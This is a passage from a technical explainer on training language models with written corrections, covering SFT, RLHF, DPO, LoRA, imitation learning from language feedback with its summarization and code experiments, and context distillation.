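# Training language models on corrections written in words

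## What does it mean to train a model on a correction written in words?

People correct language models, which are programs that continue text, in ordinary sentences such as "this summary misses the point" or "don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". Such sentences are called verbal feedback, a term that covers any free-form text about what is wrong with a model's output or how the model should behave. Most verbal feedback affects only the rest of the conversation in which it is given. Training on verbal feedback means changing the model itself, so that the correction still has its effect in later conversations where no one repeats it. Researchers tried this on small question-answering systems as early as 2016, and the wider literature on language as feedback has since grown fast. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count several hundred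 papers that use terms such as "self-correction" and "verbal feedback", up from a handful in early 2020.

### Prompt and weights

Mathematically, a language model is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The model's weights $\theta$, often billions of numbers, determine these probabilities.

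A correction $z$ can change a model's output in two ways. Someone can put it in the prompt, which changes $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged. Or someone can train the model on it, which changes the weights to $\theta'$, so that $\pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$ differs from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ even though $z$ is not in the prompt. Tayal and colleagues distinguish the two by how long the effect lasts. A message that points out a wrong division in the third step of a calculation redirects one attempt at the problem, whereas a judgment added to a training set affects every later interaction.

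The emoji sentence comes from *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), which lists the drawbacks of relying on the prompt. The correction must be included with every future query, a long list of corrections means each response takes more compute, and it becomes harder to tell which corrections apply as the list grows. Text also has advantages, since anyone can read or delete it.

### The basic training methods

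Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a dataset $D$ of prompts with target responses. It minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

For each prompt in the dataset, we take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target response. The loss is the average of these logarithms with the sign reversed, so it falls as the target responses become more probable. After each batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

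Reward-based training replaces the target response with a score. In the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any response a number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model links choices to numbers. It puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then learns to maximise

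$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the response's probability under the first divided by its probability under the second, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of responses the reward model learned from, where the reward model is accurate, and helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single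 high-scoring answer.

Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

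$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $g_\theta(y)$ stand for the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model:

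$$g_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The loss depends on how much the log probability of each response has changed since the start of training. The rejected response's change is subtracted from the preferred response's, and the difference is multiplied by $\beta$. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the pair is in the right order, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs. When training starts from the reference model, both changes are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs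 that the model still orders wrongly have the most influence on the weight updates, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. The KL penalty has no separate term in the loss; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) locates it in the reference model, the denominator in $g_\theta$.

Training with either loss can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Training changes only the thin matrices. At rank 64, which Stephan and colleagues used, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

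### Kinds of verbal feedback

The emoji sentence and "this summary misses the point" require different things from a training method. The remark about the summary is a critique of one response to one prompt, and it doesn't specify what, if anything, should change in other summaries. The emoji sentence is a standing instruction that applies to future prompts, but only in some situations. A general rule, such as "Always be nice!", applies to all future prompts. Stephan and colleagues observed in 2024 that work on training written instructions into a model had mostly dealt with general rules, and much less with conditional ones like the emoji sentence.

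Users' replies in conversation are the messiest kind of correction. The user may not mean to teach anything, and a reply like "What are you talking about?" shows that something went wrong but not what. Asking the user for a correction only partly solves this. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that asked "What should I have said instead?" when a user seemed dissatisfied. In a sample of 200 replies, 53 per cent were sentences that the chatbot could have used word for word. The others included a suggestion within a longer sentence, listed several options, or gave an order ("answer the question about having children!").

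### Why words are attractive, and why they are hard

A comparison of two answers conveys at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable. It does not show whether the better answer won on accuracy, length or tone. A reward model can infer the reason only statistically, from many pairs in which those features vary separately. A single critique can give the reason and describe what would have been better.

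The difference between a correction in words and a score matters especially for moral behaviour. When people correct each other's conduct, they usually say what was wrong, for example that a remark was true but humiliating, or that a kindness to one person broke a promise to another. Reward training gives the model only a score. If an honest but cruel answer gets a low score, the score alone doesn't indicate whether the model should become kinder or less honest. Scores are easy to collect in bulk, however, and Tayal and colleagues think this increasingly justifies losing the explanation.

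An early experiment in *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) separates the value of a teacher's words from the value of a reward. Weston trained a small neural network on questions about films, with a scripted teacher replying to answers that were right 10 per cent of the time. One method, reward-based imitation, copied the rewarded answers and ignored the teacher's words. It reached 32 per cent accuracy whether the teacher said only "right" or "wrong", added a hint, or supplied the correct answer. The other method, forward prediction, trained the network to predict the teacher's reply. It reached 34 per cent when the teacher said only "right" or "wrong", 58 per cent with hints and 57 per cent with correct answers. The teacher spoke in templates, so we can infer little from these figures about how well a network would cope with real speech.

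A written correction can't be used for training until a person or a model turns it into a form the training method can use. SFT needs a target response, DPO needs a preferred and a rejected response, and reward-based training needs a number. "This summary misses the point" is none of these, and using it as a target response would only make the model more likely to output that sentence. One way to use the correction is to rewrite the summary and fine-tune the model on the new version, which is known as imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

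A network that starts with no knowledge of English has no basis for treating "yes" as better than "no", so most of Weston's experiments added a reward from outside the conversation. But forward prediction learned without any reward, and reached 53 to 60 per cent accuracy on the film questions, compared with 21 or 22 per cent for reward-based imitation. Weston's explanation is that a learner cannot predict whether the teacher will approve of an answer without some grasp of which answer is right. The method depends partly on the wrong answers being varied. On a simpler set of questions about short stories, accuracy dropped from 93 to 68 per cent when about half the wrong answers were the same word, "bathroom".

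Later dialogue systems replaced the scripted teacher with people. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers wrote free-form replies to 10,000 answers from a network that had learned from 1,000 labelled questions. Without further rewards, the network reached 33.3 per cent accuracy with imitation alone, 35.8 with forward prediction alone and 43.1 with both. The same group found in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) that the learner did better when it could ask its teacher for a paraphrase, a relevant fact or a missing answer. Hancock and colleagues then applied the idea to small talk, training their chatbot to predict 60,000 of the replies to its question. Its accuracy at picking the right response out of 20 rose from 30.3 to 37.8 per cent when it started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, but only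 from 44.7 to 45.8 when it started with 131,000. All of these systems chose from a list of candidate answers. A current model writes its own text and can often follow a correction in its prompt, so it can do much of the interpreting itself.

### What should change, and where

Even when a correction is well understood, a training method must still determine how the model's behaviour should change and in which situations. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) uses a separate component for each. One estimates how likely it is that the correction's condition (say, "food is described as bomb") holds for the input, and the other computes what the output should be if it does. The higher the estimate, the more the new output replaces the original model's. In a language model that has learned a correction in its ordinary weights, the same weights determine both when the correction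 applies and what it changes.

The scope of a correction is the set of situations for which its author intends it. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), a study of how to alter particular predictions of a trained model, defines scope as the set of inputs whose correct output the edit changes. It singles out inputs that look as if they belong to the set and do not; Stephan and colleagues use the term near-scope for prompts of this sort. For the emoji correction, examples would be:

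- In-scope: "Write an email to my boss asking for Friday off." The draft should contain no emojis.
- Near-scope: "Write an email to my sister asking if she is free on Friday." The draft should be what it would have been without the correction.
- Out-of-scope: "Why are there two tides a day?" The correction has no bearing on the answer.

With $S(z)$ for the scope of correction $z$, the aim is to find new weights $\theta'$ such that

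$$\pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \approx \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) & \text{if } x \in S(z), \\ \pi_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line takes for granted that the model handles the correction properly when it has it in the prompt, which it may not.

Suppose a user tells a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss. The model overgeneralizes if the correction affects prompts outside its scope, such as a request for an email to the user's sister. It undergeneralizes if it doesn't apply the correction everywhere it should. For example, it might drop emojis from "an email to my boss" but keep them in an email to Dana, whom the user has just described as the boss. A test has to include prompts both inside and outside the correction's scope, because a model can avoid overgeneralizing by ignoring the correction and avoid undergeneralizing by never using emojis.

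The wording of a correction also doesn't always make clear where it applies. If a user tells a model not to use emojis in emails to their boss, the correction doesn't literally cover chat messages to the boss. But the probable reason for it, that emojis look unprofessional to the boss, applies to those messages too.

The training losses do not limit where a correction applies. Stephan and colleagues point out that training on examples of the wanted behaviour does not constrain the model's behaviour in other contexts. SFT and DPO both average the loss over the prompts in the dataset, so if every prompt is an email to a boss, a model that stops using emojis everywhere can reach the same loss as one that stops only in those emails.

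## How does fine-tuning on rewritten answers work?

Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) was first used to improve summaries. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, rewrite summaries that people had criticised, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rewritten versions. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with fifty times as much feedback and named the method. The models in these experiments are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

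### One round of ILF

For summaries, a round goes as follows:

1. A language model writes a summary of a post.
2. A person writes feedback on the summary, for example that it leaves out what the writer wants advice about.
3. A refinement model receives the post, the summary and the feedback, and writes several new versions, known as refinements. The 2023 study used five per post.
4. A model scores each refinement. Its prompt contains the first summary, the feedback and the refinement, and asks whether the new text incorporates the feedback. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". These probabilities depend on how the question is worded, so Scheurer and colleagues averaged over five wordings.
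5. The refinement with the highest score becomes the target response for the post, and the model learns from these pairs by SFT.

The training examples leave out the first summary and the feedback, so the model has to learn to write the better summary from the post alone. The updated model can then write first summaries for another round. A model can also criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, so the feedback doesn't have to come from people.

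Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, used ILF to train a model that writes computer programs. One example task is to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The first program sorts the list and adds the first three numbers, and the feedback is that it needs to ignore negative numbers and zero. The refined program has one extra line, which removes those numbers before sorting. The training example consists of the task and the refined program, and nothing in it marks the extra line as the correction.

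### Where the loss comes from

Scheurer and colleagues derive this procedure from a description of an ideal model. Let $R(x,y)$ be the quality of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The ideal model gives each response a probability that rises exponentially with its quality:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta R(x,y)\bigr).$$

A larger $\beta$ concentrates the probability on the best responses. In the RLHF objective it has the opposite effect, because the solution contains the reward divided by $\beta$. The ILF target also omits the reference model, which is a factor in the RLHF solution, so it doesn't favour responses that the model was already likely to give.

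Training should bring the model $\pi_\theta$ as close as possible to this target, which means minimising the average KL divergence from $p^*$ to $\pi_\theta$. For one prompt, the divergence is

$$\sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log p^*(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The first sum does not depend on the weights $\theta$. Minimising the rest is the same as SFT on responses drawn from $p^*$.

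Unfortunately, no one can draw responses from $p^*$, because that would require knowing the quality of every possible response. Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from some other distribution $q$ and giving each response a weight that corrects for the difference:

$$\sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

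If $q$ produces a certain response twice as often as $p^*$ would, the response gets a weight of one half. The closer $q$ is to $p^*$, the fewer samples this takes, and human feedback is supposed to bring it close. In ILF, $q$ is the whole process that leads to a refinement. With $y_0$ for the first answer, $z$ for the feedback and $\pi_\psi$ for the refinement model,

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\,z} \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y_0)\; \pi_\psi(y \mid x, y_0, z).$$

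Drawing from $q$ is easy, since it only means carrying out the first three steps of the round. Calculating $q$ for a particular refinement is not, because the sum covers every possible first answer and everything a person might write about it. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that $q$ has the same value for all the refinements of a given prompt. They also replace the unknown quality $R(x,y)$ with the yes/no score from step 4. After division by their total, the weights of $N$ refinements with scores $R_1, \dots, R_N$ are

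$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\beta R_j)}.$$

Suppose five refinements score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the best one gets a weight of 0.24 and the worst 0.16. With $\beta = 50$, the best one gets 0.993. As $\beta$ goes to infinity its weight goes to 1, and the loss becomes the SFT loss on the best refinement $y^\star$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ILF}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)\right].$$

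$q$ measures how often the process produces a given refinement, so treating it as constant is an approximation. Scheurer and colleagues justify this by arguing that the quality of human feedback should make the refinements about equally good, but equally good refinements can still differ in how often they are produced. At a moderate $\beta$, the error would matter. If the refinement model added a friendly closing sentence to four out of five refinements, whatever the feedback, correct weights would cancel this excess on average. With weights that ignore $q$, the trained model would learn to add such sentences too.

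In the limit of large $\beta$ this error disappears, because $\exp(\beta R)$ outgrows any fixed ratio between two values of $q$, so the refinement with the highest score wins. But the target $p^*$ then puts all its probability on the single best response that exists, and the best of five refinements may be far from that. The model learns to imitate whichever of the five refinements has the highest yes/no score. If the refinement model never writes a certain kind of good summary, or if the score ranks the wrong one highest, no later step can correct this.

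The limit of infinite $\beta$ also weakens one of the arguments for ILF. Scheurer and colleagues argue that ILF should yield many different good answers, whereas reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward. The target does have this variety at a moderate $\beta$. At an infinite $\beta$ it has none, unless several responses tie for the highest reward, and any variety in the trained model comes from randomness in the first answers, the feedback and the refinements.

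### Could the models follow the feedback?

ILF needs a refinement model that can act on feedback. To find out which models could, Scheurer and colleagues generated sentences that contained up to ten insults and the words "nice person". Each model had to remove one to three specified insults and leave everything else unchanged. For example, it had to remove only "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot".

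The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time. The model with 6.7 billion weights did so 8.2 per cent of the time, and the two smaller ones less than 2 per cent. Versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions did no better, with 35.8 per cent for the largest and 6.0 per cent or less for the others. Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the models with 175 billion weights were usable, although even these failed on most sentences. Far smaller models can now use written feedback. In Chen and colleagues' code study, a model with 6.1 billion weights learned to do so from 44 examples.

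### The summarization study

The 2023 study used 5,000 Reddit posts. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote three summaries of each post. An annotator compared two of the summaries and chose the better one, described the most important shortcoming of the third, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The feedback concerned missing information in 77 per cent of cases, factual accuracy in 16 per cent and coherence in 5 per cent.

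The instruction-following model also wrote the refinements and scored them. OpenAI did not allow customers to fine-tune that model, so Scheurer and colleagues trained the original GPT-3 with 175 billion weights instead. This departs from the procedure, because the model that learned from the feedback was not the one whose summaries the annotators had criticised.

Human raters then ranked summaries of 698 other posts. A method's win rate is the share of posts on which they ranked its summary above an annotator's, with a tie counting as half a win. There were two rounds of rating. The table gives the win rates in per cent, with standard errors between 1.6 and 1.9 points. All the training used 5,000 examples.

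| Method | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5 | – |
| SFT on its first summaries | 27.3 | – |
| SFT on human summaries | 28.9 | 35.4 |
| ILF | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Instruction-following GPT-3, best of 64 | higher than ILF | 45.1 |
| ILF, best of 64 | – | 50.8 |

In the best-of-64 methods, a model writes 64 summaries of each post and a reward model picks one. The reward model learned from 5,000 comparisons in which the annotators chose between two summaries.

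ILF and SFT on human summaries seem to have done about equally well. ILF's win rate was 2.4 points higher in the first rating, where each figure has a standard error of 1.7, and 0.6 points higher in the second. Scheurer and colleagues emphasise that ILF did better even though the human summaries were of higher quality than the refinements. They argue that the refinements were easier to imitate, since the model trained on them predicted unseen refinements better than the model trained on human summaries predicted unseen human summaries. More than half of ILF's lead over the instruction-following model did not come from feedback, because SFT on the uncorrected first summaries raised the win rate from 22.5 to 27.3 per cent.

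The reward model did better than ILF with much less human work. Annotators took about 62 seconds on average to choose between two summaries, 183 seconds to write feedback and 196 seconds to write an ideal summary, or about 85, 250 and 270 hours for 5,000 of each. Writing feedback was therefore hardly quicker than writing a new summary. However, best-of-64 selection has to generate 64 summaries every time someone uses the system, whereas a model trained with ILF generates one.

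Combining the two methods gave the best result. Raters liked the summaries about as much as those written by annotators, preferring them 50.8 per cent of the time. Scheurer and colleagues infer that a model learns different things from written feedback and from choices between summaries. That may be right, but they did not apply best-of-64 selection to a model trained on human summaries or on the uncorrected first summaries, so it's unclear how much of the last 5.7 points came from the feedback and how much from fine-tuning of any kind.

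They also tried keeping the feedback in the training target, so the model learned to critique a first summary and then refine it. This lowered the win rate to 26.1 per cent, which they attribute to the greater difficulty of producing both texts.

### How much did the feedback contribute?

A model might write a better summary simply because someone asks for a second attempt. To separate this from the effect of the feedback, Scheurer and colleagues had raters compare several kinds of rewritten summary with the first summary, on 500 posts:

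- Refinements written without feedback won 59.4 per cent of the time.
- Refinements written with feedback won 63.9 per cent.
- The best of five refinements written with feedback won 69.1 per cent.
- Summaries written by annotators won 83.2 per cent.

Since 50 per cent would mean no improvement, the ILF refinements gained 19.1 points. Asking for a rewrite accounts for 9.4 of them, adding the feedback for 4.5 and selection for 5.2. Some of the gain from selection should also be credited to the feedback, because the selecting model had to check whether each refinement incorporated it. Scheurer and colleagues didn't test selection among refinements written without feedback, so the feedback could have contributed anywhere from about 4.5 to 9.7 points.

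The raters also checked whether each refined summary addressed the main point of the feedback. The selected refinements did so in 57.4 per cent of cases, and randomly picked ones in 49.6 per cent. Refinements written without the feedback addressed the same point in 30.8 per cent, presumably because most of the feedback was about missing information, which a rewrite has a fair chance of adding. If the 57.4 per cent rate also holds for the training posts, more than four in ten of the summaries used for training still had the flaw the annotator had pointed out.

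The yes/no question was a weak filter for refinements. On 200 other posts, raters preferred the refinement it selected to a random one 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.0 per cent for the longest refinement. Raters may have preferred longer summaries because they had more room for the missing information, or just because they were longer. Either way, ILF may have partly trained the model to write longer summaries.

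These measurements concern the overall quality of the summaries. They don't show whether any particular piece of feedback changed how the model handles similar posts, which someone correcting a model would want to know. Three quarters of the feedback was about missing information, so the model could improve by learning a general lesson to leave out less.

### Why 100 examples were enough in 2022 but not in 2023

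Two experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether ILF works with very little data. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on refinements of only 100 summaries, and its summaries had a win rate of 51.0 per cent against human ones. SFT on the uncorrected first summaries reached 44.0 per cent, and the instruction-following model reached 35.0 per cent without further training. When the same group used 100 examples in 2023, ILF and SFT on the first summaries tied at 19.6 per cent, below the instruction-following model's 22.5 per cent.

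Part of the drop comes from a harder comparison. The 2022 comparison used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The 2023 comparison used annotators' summaries, which raters preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 72 per cent of the time. But a harder comparison lowers every method's win rate, so it can't explain why ILF lost its advantage over the other two methods.

The feedback itself is a more likely reason. In 2022 the researchers wrote it themselves, following instructions to state how the summary could be improved, so it often described what the ideal summary would contain. In 2023 the feedback came from 31 annotators, who could write their criticism in any form. The method of selecting refinements also suggests that this difference mattered. In 2022 the researchers generated 20 refinements per post and chose the one whose embedding (a list of numbers representing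 a text's meaning) was most similar to that of the feedback. This works if the feedback resembles the summary it describes. With the annotators' feedback, raters preferred the refinement chosen this way to a random one only 48.3 per cent of the time.

Feedback also improved the refinements more in 2022 than in 2023. In 2022, refinements written without feedback were no better than the first summaries, with a win rate of 50.3 per cent, and feedback raised this to 60.5 per cent. In 2023, feedback raised the win rate from 59.4 to 63.9 per cent.

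Chance and bias may also have contributed. The 2022 test had only 100 posts, and in a direct comparison ILF beat SFT on the first summaries 57 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. The researchers also ranked the final summaries themselves. The prompts and training settings differed too, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The evidence is too weak to call the 2022 result wrong, but that result probably depended on feedback from people who knew what the method needed.

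### The code study

Programs are a better test of the method in one respect, because a computer can run them to check whether they are correct. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion weights. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short programming exercises with three automatic tests each. These tests replaced the yes/no question, so only refinements that passed all three became training examples.

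CodeGen-Mono wrote 30 programs for each exercise, and none worked for 321 of the exercises. For these, annotators picked a wrong program, explained in words what was wrong and how to fix it, and repaired it themselves. Each annotation took 27 minutes on average and cost 23 dollars. One copy of CodeGen-Mono learned from 44 of the annotated programs how to use feedback to repair a program. It then received feedback on wrong programs for 128 other exercises and produced at least one working repair for 61 per cent of them. These repairs gave 78 training examples for a second copy, which learned to write the repaired program from the exercise description.

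Chen and colleagues measured the result on 100 further exercises by pass@1, the probability that a single program passes all the tests. The scores were:

- 26 per cent for CodeGen-Mono without further training
- 22 per cent after SFT on the solutions that come with MBPP
- 33 per cent after SFT on the annotators' repairs
- 36 per cent after ILF

The 2024 journal article reports a rise from 22 to 36 per cent, while the first version, from 2023, reports a 10-point improvement from the same results. The 14-point gain compares ILF with SFT on the MBPP solutions, which made the model worse. The better measure of what ILF added is the 10-point gain over the model without further training. The test had only 100 exercises, so the 3-point difference between ILF and the annotators' repairs means little.

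Chen and colleagues tested whether the repairs depended on the feedback by giving CodeGen-Mono, before any training, either the right feedback for each program or feedback written for a different program. The model had a 13.8 per cent chance of producing at least one working repair in ten attempts with the right feedback, and a 4.0 per cent chance with the wrong feedback. Training on the 44 examples raised the chance with the right feedback to 47 per cent. Repairs were less likely to work when the feedback addressed more bugs.

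Model feedback was a poor substitute for human feedback at the time. When InstructGPT, an instruction-following relative of GPT-3, wrote both the feedback and the repairs, CodeGen-Mono reached at most 25 per cent in the main comparison, and using more exercises did not close the gap with ILF. In samples of 50 pieces of feedback from each source, InstructGPT's feedback addressed 1.1 bugs on average and the annotators' addressed 1.8. InstructGPT also sometimes replied that a wrong program was correct. The main comparison changed both the feedback and the repairs, but when people wrote the feedback and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 made the repairs, the scores were 34 and 32 per cent, which suggests that the feedback was the weaker part. Chen and colleagues expected the difference between human and model feedback to shrink as models improved.

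### How far did ILF move the model?

In both studies, the refinements were closer to what the model would have written anyway than answers written from scratch were. The MBPP solutions included more programs to which CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability than the refinements did. Chen and colleagues argue that learning from refinements should therefore require smaller changes to the weights. Self-distillation takes this idea further by training the model to match the probabilities it produces itself when given the feedback.

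The pattern was reversed for summaries. Scheurer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between GPT-3 before and after fine-tuning. With the fine-tuned model as the first distribution, it was 1.10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) after ILF, 0.83 after SFT on the first summaries and 0.55 after SFT on human summaries. With the original model first, the figures were 0.60, 0.43 and 0.12. ILF changed the model most, although GPT-3 had assigned higher probability to the refinements than to the human summaries before training. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that the larger change may partly explain why ILF did better with the raters.

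A training mistake may also have contributed to the difference in KL. The fine-tuning included a small extra loss for predicting the Reddit posts themselves. When training on 1,000 examples, Scheurer and colleagues accidentally switched this loss off for ILF and for SFT on the first summaries, but not for SFT on human summaries. If the KL figures come from those models, the refinements may explain less of the difference than they seem to.

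Scheurer and colleagues compared the models on 64 tokens of text written without a prompt, rather than on summaries. The figures are therefore relevant to the scope of a correction, because they show how much the model's text changed outside the task it was trained for. An easy target evidently doesn't guarantee a small change, though the figures don't show whether the change was harmful.

When ILF is repeated, new training can also undo the effects of earlier feedback. In a small experiment with 100 posts per round, Scheurer and colleagues compared a model trained in three successive rounds with one trained in a single stage on 300 first-round refinements. Raters had no clear preference, choosing the three-round model 50.9 per cent of the time. But when the original GPT-3 was trained on the refinements from all three rounds together, raters chose it over the same single-stage model 55.6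 per cent of the time. The researchers tentatively suggest that the later rounds produced better refinements, but that training on one round after another made the model forget what it had learned. The evidence is thin, because combining the refinements from two rounds brought no gain (48.9 per cent). If the explanation is right, a developer who collects corrections over time should keep the old refinements and train on them together with the new ones.

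## How is a general rule trained into a model?

ILF needs new feedback for every answer it corrects. A single general rule, such as "Always be nice!", is enough to generate any number of training examples, as long as some model can follow the rule when it is in the prompt. If a rule applies only in particular situations, the examples must also show where it doesn't apply.

### Context distillation

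The most direct method is context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a certain text were in its prompt, even when it isn't. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They used 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, rather than a written rule. In the conversations, an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Including them in the prompt improved the model's behaviour but used up part of the context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once).

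Fine-tuning a model on a text has a different effect from putting the text in its prompt. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a language model will almost certainly continue with 64. A model fine-tuned on the same list is unlikely to begin a new text with 64, although it soon follows the pattern if someone starts counting.

Context distillation uses two copies of the model. The teacher keeps the original weights $\theta_0$ and has the rule $z$ in its prompt. The student has only the prompt $x$, and training changes its weights $\theta$ to minimise

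$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, z)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]\Bigr].$$

As with ILF, this amounts to SFT on responses sampled from the target distribution. Unlike the ILF target, this one can be sampled from simply by putting the rule in the prompt. The simplest form of context distillation therefore samples answers with the rule in the prompt, removes the rule, and fine-tunes the model on the resulting prompt-answer pairs.

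A more efficient form compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position. With $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the divergence for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, z)}\Bigl[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr]\Bigr].$$

Suppose the rule is "Give temperatures in Celsius" and the prompt asks how hot the oven should be for roast potatoes. After the words "Set the oven to", the teacher gives "200" a probability of 0.8 and "400" a probability of 0.1. The student gives them 0.2 and 0.7. Both divide the remaining 0.1 among other tokens in the same way. The divergence at this position is

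$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.91.$$

Training raises the student's probability for "200" and lowers it for "400". Once they reach 0.7 and 0.2, the divergence is down to 0.04. SFT would use only one answer sampled from the teacher. One time in ten that answer would be "400", and the update would go in the wrong direction. Over many samples the average update is the same, but single updates are noisier. For this reason, *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) compares distributions. It approximates the teacher's distribution with 100 sampled tokens, because storing a probability for each of the 50,000 to 100,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary takes a lot of memory.

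Even a perfect student copies the teacher's mistakes. In the example, it would still write "400" one time in ten.

Snell and colleagues tested the method with written instructions for ten language tasks, using a model with 11 billion weights. The teacher's prompt contained a description of the task, two good examples and two bad ones. The student's prompt contained only the input, which made it 11 times shorter. The teacher scored 43.4 on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The student scored 9.0 before training, when nothing indicated what the task was, and 34.7 afterwards. Training therefore recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the instructions.

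Distillation lost less in Askell and colleagues' experiments. People who talked to both versions preferred the model with the conversations in its prompt to the distilled model about 53 per cent of the time. The two models reduced toxic language by similar amounts.

### The choice of practice prompts

The student can learn only from the prompts in $D$, so a poor choice of prompts can teach it the wrong condition for applying a rule. Snell and colleagues showed this with four classification tasks, each identified by a number. The teacher had a task's written instructions, while the student had only its number. After the student had learned which task each number stood for, the researchers shuffled the numbers and trained it again to see whether new instructions could overwrite old ones.

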